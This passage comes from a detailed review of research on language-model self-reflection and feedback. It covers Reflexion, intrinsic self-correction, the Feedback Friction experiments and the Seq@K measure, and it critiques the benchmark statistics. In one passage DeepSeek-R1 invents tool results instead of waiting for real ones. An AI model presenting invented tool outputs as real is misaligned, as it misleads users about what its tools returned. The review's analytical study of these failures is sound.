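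| Tests | Reflection | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Only the full method, with both tests and reflection, beat the baseline. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, so it had to keep revising until it ran out of attempts. According to Shinn and colleagues, it damaged some good programs this way. With tests but no reflection, the agent saw which tests had failed and immediately tried to repair the program. The tests and the Rust compiler, which prints detailed error messages, caught mistakes, but the repairs didn't address them.

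Shinn and colleagues conclude that debugging by trial and error without reflection is ineffective on hard problems. That conclusion is too strong for a difference of four programs out of 50 (8 points). Even in the most favourable case, where the full method solved four extra problems and lost none, all four differences would fall in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The 52% score also differs from the baseline by four programs, but that difference has a plausible mechanism and the paper's MBPP result is consistent with it.

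If the pattern is real, an agent that reflects on its work without knowing whether the user is satisfied is like the agent without tests, and may well spoil a draft the user would have accepted.

### A small model and an online shop

Shinn and colleagues also report two cases in which Reflexion made little or no difference. In one, StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs that hardly varied. They infer that the ability to specify one's own corrections emerges in stronger, larger models.

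That inference rests on one weak model and one benchmark. Among the stronger models in the HotpotQA table, the gain doesn't grow with ability. GPT-4 gained 12 points with search, no more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, while text-davinci-003 gained 25.

A weak model can also fail before it writes the note. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) describes tests of Reflexion without an answer key, in which the model had to judge its own answer and reflected only if it thought the answer was wrong. The smaller model never reflected, so the published method had no effect. StarChat-beta had unit tests, but it had to write them itself, so its unchanged score doesn't show whether the tests, notes or repairs were at fault.

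The other case was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Of the paper's tasks, it is the closest to serving a user's wishes. Shinn and colleagues ran the agent on 100 requests and stopped after four attempts because it showed no signs of improvement and no clear advantage over ReAct. They also reported that its reflections on failed purchases weren't helpful.

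Their explanation is that WebShop requires more varied exploration than the other tasks. In ALFWorld, the agent can see from its observations what it can do. In HotpotQA, a loosely worded search often finds the right Wikipedia article. A shop's search engine handles ambiguous wording badly, so the agent has to try quite different queries, but a note about the last failure tends to keep it near the same products. Bai and colleagues show one such case, in which the agent with reflections failed six times in a row, while an agent that simply retried tried a different product and succeeded on the second attempt.

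Shinn and colleagues concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks of this kind, but newer results are mixed. Bai and colleagues gave three 2026 models six attempts at each of 100 WebShop requests. Reflections raised the success rate from 39% to 55% with GPT-5.4 nano, well beyond what chance would explain. The rate rose from 45% to 51% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and fell from 50% to 46% with GLM-4.7-FlashX, but either change could be noise.

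Sparse feedback may also have contributed to the poor reflections. In the 2023 experiment, the agent learned only that it had failed and had to guess which part of the request it had missed. A customer who receives the wrong shade of make-up can say so, but the customer in WebShop only writes the request and never comments on the purchase.

The 2023 work comes closest to using a user's comments in a demonstration in Shinn's slides. Someone asks GPT-3.5 Turbo for a sentence of 11 words, gets one of 10, and asks the model to check word by word whether it has exactly 11. The model counts, apologises and writes another, which has 12. Asked to check again, it writes a third, which has 11, and a last check confirms this. The request to check is the same whether the sentence is right or wrong, so the model has to find the error itself.

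## Independent re-tests of self-reflection

In most of Shinn and colleagues' experiments, something outside the model, such as an answer key or the game itself, checked the model's work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, removed that check to test what they call intrinsic self-correction, where the model reviews and revises its answer using only what it already knows. The models they tested are several generations old, but the results explain much of what later researchers found.

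### The same questions with and without an answer key

Huang and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; CommonSenseQA, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge; and the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, which the models had to answer from memory. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again in light of the review. It could review and revise at most twice.

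The researchers ran this procedure in two ways. In one, the software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. Researchers call the result of this comparison an oracle label. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer without these labels.

| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, with labels | Two rounds, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
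| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49% | 59% | 43% |

Every score rose with labels and fell without them. The HotpotQA changes were ten questions or fewer, and Huang and colleagues left that test out of their closer analysis because it was so small. GPT-3.5's fall on CommonSenseQA, however, was a net loss of about 415 of 1,221 questions.

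A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $s$ the fraction of right answers that the model spoils, and $f$ the fraction of wrong answers that it fixes. After the revision, its accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)f,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{f}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

With labels, $s$ is zero because the model never revises a right answer, so accuracy can't fall. Without labels, the requirement becomes harder to meet as the model's initial accuracy rises. In the GSM8K sample, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 178. Because it began with only nine wrong answers, it had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones to raise its accuracy.

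GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably judge whether their own reasoning is correct. They suggest that the first answer is already about the best the model can do with the question, so a request to review it adds no information. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often sound relevant, and the request seems to have pushed GPT-3.5 towards one of them.

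They also tried several wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, including one in which they told the model its answer might be correct or incorrect. None raised either model's score above that of its first answers. GPT-4 Turbo came closest on GSM8K, where it answered one fewer question correctly out of 200 after a plain request to verify the answer and explain.

On multiple-choice questions, labels also give away part of the answer, so a gain with labels doesn't show that the reviews were any good. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. A program that crossed out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would fix a quarter of the mistakes in the first round and a third of the remaining ones in the second, or half in all. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers. Guessing would take GPT-4 to 91.0%, but it reached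 only 85.5% by reviewing, probably because it often stuck to its first answer.

### Voting and better instructions

Reviewing an answer takes extra model calls that could instead generate new answers. Huang and colleagues compared debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, with self-consistency, a majority vote among independent answers, using the same number of responses for each. An older version of GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of GSM8K problems with a single answer. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and voting reached 85.3%. With nine, debate reached 83.0% and voting reached 88.2%.

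The researchers didn't compare the vote directly with a single model reviewing its own work, but their other results suggest the vote would do better. A vote among three answers raised the score by almost six points, to 82.5%. Two rounds of self-review took five model calls and lowered the newer version's score by about one point.

Majority voting works only when answers are numbers or options that software can count. There is no obvious way to take a majority vote among architecture diagrams, for example. For an agent that writes code or moves objects, the equivalent control is to resample and use the verifier to identify a successful attempt.

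Huang and colleagues also re-tested Self-Refine, in which a model comments on its own drafts. On one of its tasks, writing a text that satisfies a set of constraints, Madaan and colleagues had reported a rise from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues reran it with the same prompts, the score rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. They noticed that the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt. When they included the full instructions from the start, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

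In ordinary use, the first instructions are often incomplete. For example, a user may think of a bike shed only after seeing a diagram, and the agent could not have learned about it by reviewing its own work.

### When tests and tools supply the signal

An obvious objection to Huang and colleagues is that agents usually get outside feedback, such as when a program crashes, a search returns nothing, or a game rejects an impossible move. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, largely supports this objection. It found that self-correction works well when a task offers reliable outside feedback. When the feedback came only from a prompted model, the survey found no convincing success except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

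Even when a model has a reliable signal that its attempt failed, it must still work out why. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) tested models that explained and repaired programs that had failed unit tests. Compared with using the same amount of compute to write more programs, the gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent. They grew substantially when a stronger model wrote the explanation. This suggests that the models' main weakness was in diagnosing the errors, since the tests had already shown that the programs were wrong.

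### Two attempts at a physics puzzle

Several newer experiments test Reflexion on agents that do get outside feedback. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, the agent places a ball in a simulated scene to make two other objects touch. In one puzzle, the ball has to land on a catapult and fling another ball at a target. The agent can test placements and see where things land. After a failed attempt, a model writes a note of at most five sentences, citing specific coordinates or collisions, and the agent gets one more attempt.

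The published comparison is with a single ReAct attempt. To account for the extra attempt, the last column below applies the Pass@K formula to each ReAct average. This gives an upper limit on what two full-length ReAct attempts could achieve without a note.

| Model and puzzle | One ReAct attempt | Reflexion, two attempts | Limit for two ReAct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, catapult | 11.0% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
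| Claude Sonnet 4.6, pass the parcel | 20.0% | 32.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, down to earth | 63.3% | 76.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-body problem | 12.0% | 27.9% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, down to earth | 8.3% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, two-body problem | 7.3% | 8.0% | 14.1% |

At first sight, the self-reflection notes helped Claude little. Reflexion nearly doubled its score on the catapult task, but two attempts without the notes might have done the same.

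However, Reflexion's attempts seem to have been only about half as long as ReAct's, which could take up to 25 turns. The paper's appendix gives the limit for a Reflexion attempt as 12 turns in one sentence and 25 in another, but only 12 fits the reported average of about 20 turns for both attempts together. If the limit was 12, two short attempts with a note between them solved almost twice as many catapult puzzles as one long attempt, in slightly fewer turns and with about 40% fewer tokens. Restarting also clears the failed placements out of the context, so a test of two short attempts without a note is needed to show whether the note caused the improvement.

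The best evidence for the notes comes from Qwen2.5 7B, whose score on the two-body problem is above the limit, but only by about five points, or fewer than three of the 50 puzzles. One of the smallest model's scores fell. Chance or a shorter first attempt could explain the drop. Bad advice can't, because a puzzle counted as solved if either attempt succeeded, and the agent made the first attempt before it had any advice.

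### Several critics instead of one

When Ozer and colleagues replicated Reflexion with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the agent's reflections often restated or defended the faulty reasoning. In programming tasks, the agent sometimes produced almost the same program, with the same faulty loop or off-by-one error, even though it had been told that the program had failed.

Their remedy, Multi-Agent Reflexion, replaces the single self-critic with a panel. The panel has a verifier, a skeptic, a logician and a creative thinker for quiz questions, and a senior engineer, a test engineer and a code reviewer for code. Each member diagnoses the failure and responds to the others for up to two rounds, then a judge merges their views into one note. All of them are GPT-3.5 with different instructions.

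On HotpotQA, the panel solved 47 of the 100 questions and ordinary Reflexion solved 44, a difference too small to mean much. Some of the remaining failures were again sound answers that the exact-match check rejected.

The HumanEval result looks stronger. GPT-3.5 scored 67.1% alone, 76.4% with Reflexion and 82.6% with the panel. But ordinary Reflexion got two attempts at each problem and the panel got three. The panel also needed about three times as many model calls, roughly 300 to 400 per task. Ozer and colleagues didn't compare the panel with fresh attempts using the same number of calls, and the debate results from Huang and colleagues are a reason to want that comparison. Critics with different personas may well suggest different fixes, but they are also likely to misunderstand the same things because they use the same model.

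### Thinking during the attempt

A reflection comes after the attempt has failed. In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) argue that the agent should do this thinking earlier. Before each action, a ReflAct agent describes its current situation in relation to the goal, whereas a ReAct agent thinks mostly about what to do next.

In one of their ALFWorld examples, the agent has to chill a lettuce. It picks up the lettuce from a countertop and tries to cool it with the fridge while still standing there, and the game returns the message that nothing happens. The agent writes that it has to be at the fridge to cool the lettuce, walks over and succeeds. The Reflexion agent that overlooked the desk lamp received the same message and carried on as before.

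This change to the thoughts raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 85.1% to 93.3% with GPT-4o, and from 29.1% to 60.5% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When the small model merely stated its situation or its goal, it did worse than with ReAct, so the benefit seems to come from relating the two.

Kim and colleagues then added Reflexion, with three rounds of retries, to ReAct, to ReflAct and to an agent that wrote no thoughts. They tested each combination in ALFWorld and in Jericho, a collection of text adventure games. The retries usually helped, except in Jericho when a Llama model used ReAct or no thoughts. ReAct with Reflexion never matched ReflAct's first attempt. With GPT-4o, adding Reflexion to ReflAct raised the number of ALFWorld tasks solved from 125 to 127 out of 134 (94.8%). Retrying without Reflexion could easily account for the two extra tasks, but the study did not test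 this.

Better thinking during the attempt therefore helped more than reflection afterwards, and it left fewer failures to reflect on. It also has an advantage in tasks that don't restart, where the agent may have to notice a mistake before its next action to avoid the consequences.

### Longer tasks and a small model

*Agent-Reflex*, which tests the small model Qwen3-8B on five tool-use benchmarks, reports the least favourable result for Reflexion. On VitaBench, which has the longest tasks, the model scored 11.4% alone, 6.8% with Reflexion and 7.3% with ExpeL, the method that collects rules across tasks. VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services, travel bookings and tasks that combine them. On the other four benchmarks, the model scored higher with Reflexion than alone, for example 34.5% against 26.2% on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

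The paper attributes the drop to critics that have no more knowledge than the agent that failed. This is plausible, but most of Reflexion's loss came from the in-store tasks, where its score fell from 24.8% to 11.0%. In the other three categories, it fell by 2.5 points or less, so the scores don't show a general weakness on long tasks.

The comparison may also be uneven. The paper took most baseline scores from earlier publications and reran methods only where no score existed. Reflexion's scores in the four categories are all whole numbers, while most of the base model's aren't, which suggests the two come from different numbers of runs. Repeating the comparison with identical settings would be more useful than trying to explain the gap.

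### Do reasoning models still gain?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and often notice and correct mistakes as they do, so a separate reflection step might be redundant. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) compared a ReAct attempt with up to five rounds of Reflexion on nine kinds of task. The comparison used three ordinary models, such as GPT-4o, and five early reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1.

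Reasoning models and ordinary models both did better with Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues had seen no progress in WebShop, a simulated shop, but here DeepSeek-R1 rose from 78% to 98% and GPT-4o from 82% to 98%. The better reasoning models levelled off after one or two rounds, while ordinary models often needed four or five.

In Zhou and colleagues' tables, the reasoning models and the ordinary models both gained an average of about 15 points across the nine tasks, which doesn't support their statement that the reasoning models appeared to gain less. This average corrects an apparent misprint: one table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for choosing tools with Reflexion as 18.18%, and another lists it as 78.18%. With the lower score, the ordinary models would have gained less than the reasoning models.

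It is unclear how much of this comes from reflection, because there was again no run with plain retries. A capable model also levels off quickly with plain retries. One of the nine tasks was a yes-or-no question about whether a request needs a tool, so a failed attempt reveals the answer. All eight models scored above 92% on that task with Reflexion, including two that did badly on almost every other task.

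The study also reports a failure that reflection did not fix. When DeepSeek-R1 had to call tools with the right parameters, it often invented the results instead of waiting for real ones. It scored 16.22% with both ReAct and Reflexion, and so did Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reflection is unlikely to catch this error if the agent treats the invented output as real.

The WebShop experiment by Bai and colleagues is still the best available evidence on whether reflection works better than plain retries for newer models. One of the three 2026 models in it gained clearly, and the other two didn't. The smart-home study by Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, which also included reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, found that reflection helped little with controlling several devices. But it tested only 250 commands, with a margin of error of about six points, so it could have missed a small gain. Reasoning models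 can clearly still benefit from another attempt after a failure, but whether they need to write a reflection first probably depends on the task.

### Conditions that predict a gain

The most dependable predictor of whether self-reflection helps is an outside check that shows the agent when to leave its work alone. A user can provide that check by saying which parts of a draft are right. A user who only asks the agent to look over a correct answer again gives it no such check, as with the models without labels, and may get back a worse answer.

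It also helps if the record of the attempt shows why it failed. In the physics puzzles, the agent could see that the ball had landed too far to the right, so a note could include a specific change to try. A bare rejection in WebShop doesn't show what went wrong.

To benefit from self-reflection, an agent needs enough ability to use advice and room for improvement. The smallest model in the physics puzzles gained almost nothing from its second attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved 92% of the catapult puzzles with ReAct alone, so a reflection step could have added at most eight percentage points.

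A note is more likely to help if its author knows something the agent doesn't. Zhou and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B produce plans with notes from different models, keeping the procedure the same. Llama succeeded on 51% of the tasks with its own notes and on 78% with notes from DeepSeek-R1. The number of retries can't explain that difference, so Llama must have used what the notes contained. But DeepSeek-R1 could solve 94% of these tasks by itself on the first try, so its notes may have given away much of the solution.

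## Experiments in which the feedback is written from the right answer

When a model reflects on a failure and then fails again, either the reflection was wrong or the model didn't act on a good one. In most self-reflection experiments, one model writes the reflection and makes the next attempt, so the final score can't separate the two explanations. Suppose the feedback is right with probability $q$. Let $u$ be the probability that the model fixes its mistake after right feedback, and $g$ the probability that it does so after wrong feedback. The fraction of mistakes it fixes is then

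$$f = qu + (1-q)g.$$

A low $f$ can come from a low $q$ or a low $u$. If the author of the feedback can see the correct answer, $q$ should be close to 1, and $f$ mostly measures how well the model uses the feedback.

Someone who writes feedback knowing the right answer can also give it away, and then the model only has to copy it. Researchers must therefore choose how much the feedback may reveal, and that choice seems to explain much of the difference between their results. Few users have an answer key, so these experiments probably show close to the best results one could expect from users' comments.

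### Ten tries with the answer masked

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten tries at each question. After a wrong answer, the model received feedback and tried again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt. The tries ended at the first correct answer, so accuracy could not fall from one try to the next.

The questions came from nine tasks. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 contain competition maths problems, TriviaQA and PopQA contain factual questions, and MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams, with GPQA covering graduate-level science. The researchers added two tasks in which the model multiplies five-digit numbers, one in ordinary arithmetic and one in base 16.

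The experiments compared three grades of feedback. The simplest was a message that the answer was wrong. In the middle grade, the model saw the correct answer, along with a worked solution if there was one, and commented on its own mistake. This resembles a Reflexion note written with access to the answer. In the best grade, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comments from the same material. The prompt told the commenting model to point out the faulty step without revealing the answer, and a filter replaced the answer with "[masked]" if it appeared anyway. In ordinary multiplication, the filter also hid the partial products, because the model could have added them up to get the answer.

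The Llama models scored higher with GPT-4.1 mini's comments than with the bare verdict. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, gains of 26.7 and 10.6 points. The smaller Llama 4 Scout gained 33.3 and 13.1 points, and the older Llama 3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6.

However, progress usually slowed after two to four tries, and every model levelled off below what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy. On AIME, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points short, or about five to seven of the 30 problems. On GPQA, the best models ended 3 to 8 points short, or between 6 and 16 of the 198 questions. In base-16 multiplication, no model got above 20%, even though the filter hid only the final sum and left the partial products visible.

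### What the target accuracy measures

The target is the accuracy of an imaginary model that acts on all the feedback it gets. Such a model would still fail when the feedback was wrong or the question was faulty. Jiang and colleagues therefore sorted the failures that remained after ten tries by cause. They don't print a formula, but their description implies one. If a model leaves a share $w$ of the questions unsolved, and a share $r$ of those failures comes from resistance to good feedback, then

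$$\text{target} = 1 - w(1-r),$$

and the shortfall is $wr$. A model that left 20% of the questions unsolved, with three quarters of those failures due to resistance, would have a target of 95% and a shortfall of 15 points.

By this definition, a model falls short if even one of its failures counts as resistance, so it isn't surprising that all the models fell short. The size of the shortfall is more informative, but it depends on how the failures were sorted.

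OpenAI's o4-mini classified the failures of two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of which reasons at length before answering. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to resistance. The lowest figure was on MMLU Pro, and both versions' figures were 100% on AIME. Some of these percentages are based on very few questions. For example, the reasoning version's 85.7% on GPQA could be six failures out of seven.

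Two people checked 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. There can't have been 50 unsolved AIME problems, so they must have checked fewer cases for AIME or counted several errors on the same problem.

It is also hard to tell whether a model ignored good advice or was unable to carry it out. One of the paper's examples asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout assumes that the points closer to the centre form a rectangle with sides half as long, and answers 1/4 instead of 1/2. The feedback explains that the region's boundaries are generally slanted lines. When the researchers ask Scout whether it has changed its understanding, it says yes and correctly restates the point about slanted lines. It then describes the region as a square and answers 1/4 again. Scout may have accepted the correction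 but not known how to calculate the area.

Another of their examples of resistance may not be a mistake. The question is which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). Scout answers wheat and mentions Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. The feedback, written from the answer key, directs it to look for an earlier crop, and Scout answers wheat again. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico, so the key is probably wrong and Scout had good reason to keep its answer.

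The multiple-choice scores are better evidence that models fail to use feedback, because they don't depend on the sorting. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that ruled out each wrong answer would find the right one within four tries. Maverick had ten tries and still ended at about 86% when told only whether its answers were right. Jiang and colleagues noticed that models often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong.

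The feedback still helped more than extra tries alone would have. In a side experiment, Llama 3.3 answered each TriviaQA question 100 times. On 122 questions, it was right at most about 10% of the time. When it attempted these 122 with feedback, it got 4% right on the first try and 75% by the end. Ten independent tries without feedback would have solved 65% of them if each try had a 10% chance of being right, and about a third if each had a 4% chance. GPT-4.1 mini's comments may have contained strong hints, but the filter removed the answer itself.

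### Why models repeat rejected answers

One possible cause is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each word. Four of the five models ran at a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next word, so some repetition was to be expected. The fifth, the reasoning version of Claude, ran at 1. Jiang and colleagues then raised the temperature for Scout and Maverick by 0.15 with each attempt. The answers became more varied, but accuracy hardly improved.

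They had more success when they also filtered out repeats. On each try, the model generated 25 answers, and the software discarded any it had already rejected and chose at random from the rest. If none were left, it chose one of the repeats. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, though not to the target. If a four-option question was still unsolved after ten tries, all 25 answers must have been repeats on at least seven of those tries, because only three of the options are wrong.

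The researchers also looked for an underlying cause. Familiarity with the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, was not consistently related to accuracy before or after feedback. Longer calculations did not make the problem worse either, since Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. Nor did the models all get stuck on the same questions. At least one of three Llama models failed on 141 of the five-digit problems, but all three failed on only one of them. On AIME, at least one model failed on 14 problems, and all three failed on five of those.

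The first version of the paper ruled out overconfidence as well, because the average probability a model gave to the words of its first answer didn't predict how much it would improve. In the final version, Jiang and colleagues report the opposite, using a different measure called semantic entropy. To calculate it, researchers sample several answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

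$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

which is 0 when every answer agrees. Low entropy means high confidence, and the models' most confident answers were the ones that resisted correction.

But when a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, resampling is also unlikely to correct it. To show that confidence makes a model resist feedback in particular, researchers would need to compare feedback with resampling on answers the model gives with equal confidence.

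### Seq@K beside Pass@K

Yen and colleagues built their study, published in October 2026, around the comparison with fresh tries. Their measure, Seq@K, is the share of tasks a model solves within $K$ attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. For $N$ tasks $x_i$, each with a verifier $V_i$ that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, both measures have the form

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le t\le K} V_i(Y_{i,t})\right].$$

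They differ in how the model $\pi_\theta$ produces its attempts $Y_{i,t}$:

$$\text{Pass@}K:\; Y_{i,t}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i), \qquad \text{Seq@}K:\; Y_{i,t}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i, H_{i,t-1}).$$

Here $H_{i,t-1}$ is the history of earlier attempts and the feedback on them. For a single task, let $p_t$ be the probability that attempt $t$ succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. Then

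$$\text{Seq@}K = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{K}(1-p_t).$$

If each attempt starts fresh, $p_t$ stays the same and the formula becomes the usual one for Pass@K. If a model has a 30% chance of success on its first attempt and feedback raises that to 50% on the next two, it succeeds within three attempts 82.5% of the time, compared with 66% without feedback.

The study covers 16 models and seven benchmarks. HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro consist of programming problems in which the solution to an easy problem helps with a harder one. AdvancedIF tests whether a model can follow complicated instructions, HealthBench uses medical conversations, and ResearchRubrics consists of research report tasks. The other two are parts of CLBench, one on specialist knowledge and one on applying systems of rules. On all but the programming problems, a language model grades each attempt against a rubric, or list of requirements.

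Three models took all five of the benchmarks that use rubrics. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks solved with five fresh attempts, then with five attempts and feedback:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 63 → 100 | 55 → 93 | 78 → 97 |
| CLBench, specialist knowledge | 7 → 50 | 13 → 30 | 3 → 27 |
| CLBench, rules | 0 → 70 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 |
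| HealthBench | 3 → 63 | 8 → 80 | 3 → 60 |
| ResearchRubrics | 3 → 27 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 7 |

These gains are far too large for extra tries to explain. They are somewhat inflated, because for each model and benchmark Yen and colleagues picked the kind of feedback that had worked best on the same tasks. They also rest on only 30 tasks per benchmark, and ten for the rules. Where the feedback drew on the rubric, the model learned part of what the grader checked for, which explains how it could solve tasks it had consistently failed.

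Final scores on the two measures have a correlation of +0.68, largely because both include the first attempt. The gains from later attempts have a correlation of −0.08, and the researchers conclude from this that Seq@K measures a separate ability. That may be true, but 11 of the 26 model-benchmark pairs gained nothing from fresh tries, and four of the seven models on AdvancedIF reached 100% with feedback, so their gains there depended only on their first-attempt scores. These limits would weaken the correlation even if the underlying abilities were linked.

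The coding results show more clearly that models differ in how well they use feedback. These are the scores on HumanEval Pro, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Five fresh attempts | With a bare "failed" | With details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

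DeepSeek V3.2 was nearly as good as Sonnet with fresh attempts, but 40 points behind when both were given details of the failed tests. Only Sonnet gained much from a verdict without details, presumably because it could work out what had gone wrong. The pattern on MBPP Pro was similar.

The test details covered up to two failed tests and included the expected output, so they sometimes supplied information missing from the task. Yen and colleagues found that in 15 of 100 tasks, the tests called a function whose name was not in the prompt. They excluded these tasks from the scores above but note that other defects may remain.

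Yen and colleagues simulated a buyer who tries out the four models on ten HumanEval Pro tasks and picks the best. A model chosen by Seq@3 went on to solve 96.8% of new tasks within five attempts with feedback, compared with 70.8% for one chosen by Pass@5, and the Pass@5 trial cost about a quarter more. With so few tasks, the advantage of choosing by Seq@3 could be anywhere from 7 to 45 points. On AdvancedIF, feedback instead narrowed the gap between the best and worst models, from 33 points to 7.

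### Revisions that miss the point or break something

Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check whether 842 revisions from four of the benchmarks followed the feedback. It labeled 44% as fully satisfying every request, 34% as satisfying the requests only in part, and 22% as satisfying none.

The 22% probably overstates how often a model ignores a typical comment, because a model that fails all five attempts adds four revisions to the count, while one that fixes everything at once adds only one. The labels are also uncertain, since no people labelled the revisions. A second labeller, Claude Sonnet, put 80% of a sample in the same categories and agreed least on the specialist knowledge tasks.

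The simplest failure is resubmitting the same answer, which can be detected without a labeller. On the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were identical to the previous attempt, as were 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code.

In one of the tasks with a missing function name, the prompt mistakenly used the name "below_zero", while the tests called "any_account_below_zero". The feedback showed this call. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen resubmitted its program unchanged twice. On the fourth attempt, it noted the mismatch and called it a copy-paste error but kept the old name, much as Llama 4 Scout had described the problem with the rectangle without acting on it. Qwen's fifth attempt was identical to its first.

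Stronger models also sometimes miss the point of the feedback. In a task from AdvancedIF, the model plays an adviser on side jobs and is told to decline other subjects. A user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answers the question and is told in the feedback that it should have declined. In its revisions, it keeps arguing that painting still matters and only changes the side job it recommends, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. It fails the same requirement on all five attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, passes on its fourth.

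Many revisions that satisfied all the feedback still failed because they broke another requirement. In one CLBench task, the model had to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. GPT-5.2 first failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16. On later attempts it failed 8, 11 and 16, then 4 and 16, then only 4, and finally only 11. On the last attempt, it met requirement 4 by flagging a damaging generalisation about a group, but it also proposed rewrites of material it should have referred to someone else, which requirement 11 forbids.

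Even a low rate of such regressions can ruin a long piece of work. On the specialist knowledge tasks, when the feedback writer could see the rubric, the models broke about 2.1% of the requirements they had initially met. If a draft meets 17 requirements and each independently has a 2.1% chance of breaking, the revision will break at least one about 30% of the time.

### What the author of the feedback knows

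On the specialist knowledge tasks, Yen and colleagues varied what the author of the feedback could see. They took the requirements that a model's first attempt had failed and counted how many its best later attempt met, pooling the results of five models:

| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired | Met requirements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with fresh attempts | 36.5% | 2.2% |
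| Its earlier answers and a bare "failed" | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| Comments from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| Comments from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% | 2.1% |

Comments from a critic without the rubric helped no more than fresh attempts. For Claude Opus 4.7 they did worse, repairing 26% of the failed requirements compared with 37% for fresh attempts. A model that reflects on its own essay is in a similar position, because it also lacks the reader's criteria.

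When the critic had the rubric, its comments doubled the repair rate, and all five models repaired between 70% and 77% of the failed requirements. Some critics only asked questions, such as whether the labels stayed consistent throughout the review, while others gave direct instructions. The critic was sometimes the model itself, as with Opus 4.7, so the improvement came from access to the rubric and didn't require a more capable critic.

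The verdict alone helped Sonnet in coding but was useless here. A programmer who learns that a program failed can go through it again and look for the bug, but an essay writer has to guess which of many possible expectations the essay missed.

### Summaries of earlier attempts

The most important result for Reflexion is about what stays in the prompt. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, the effect depended heavily on the benchmark:

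| Benchmark | Pairs of runs on a task | Change in success rate with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 360 | −14.4 points |
| ResearchRubrics | 180 | −7.2 points |
| CLBench, specialist knowledge | 180 | −6.1 points |
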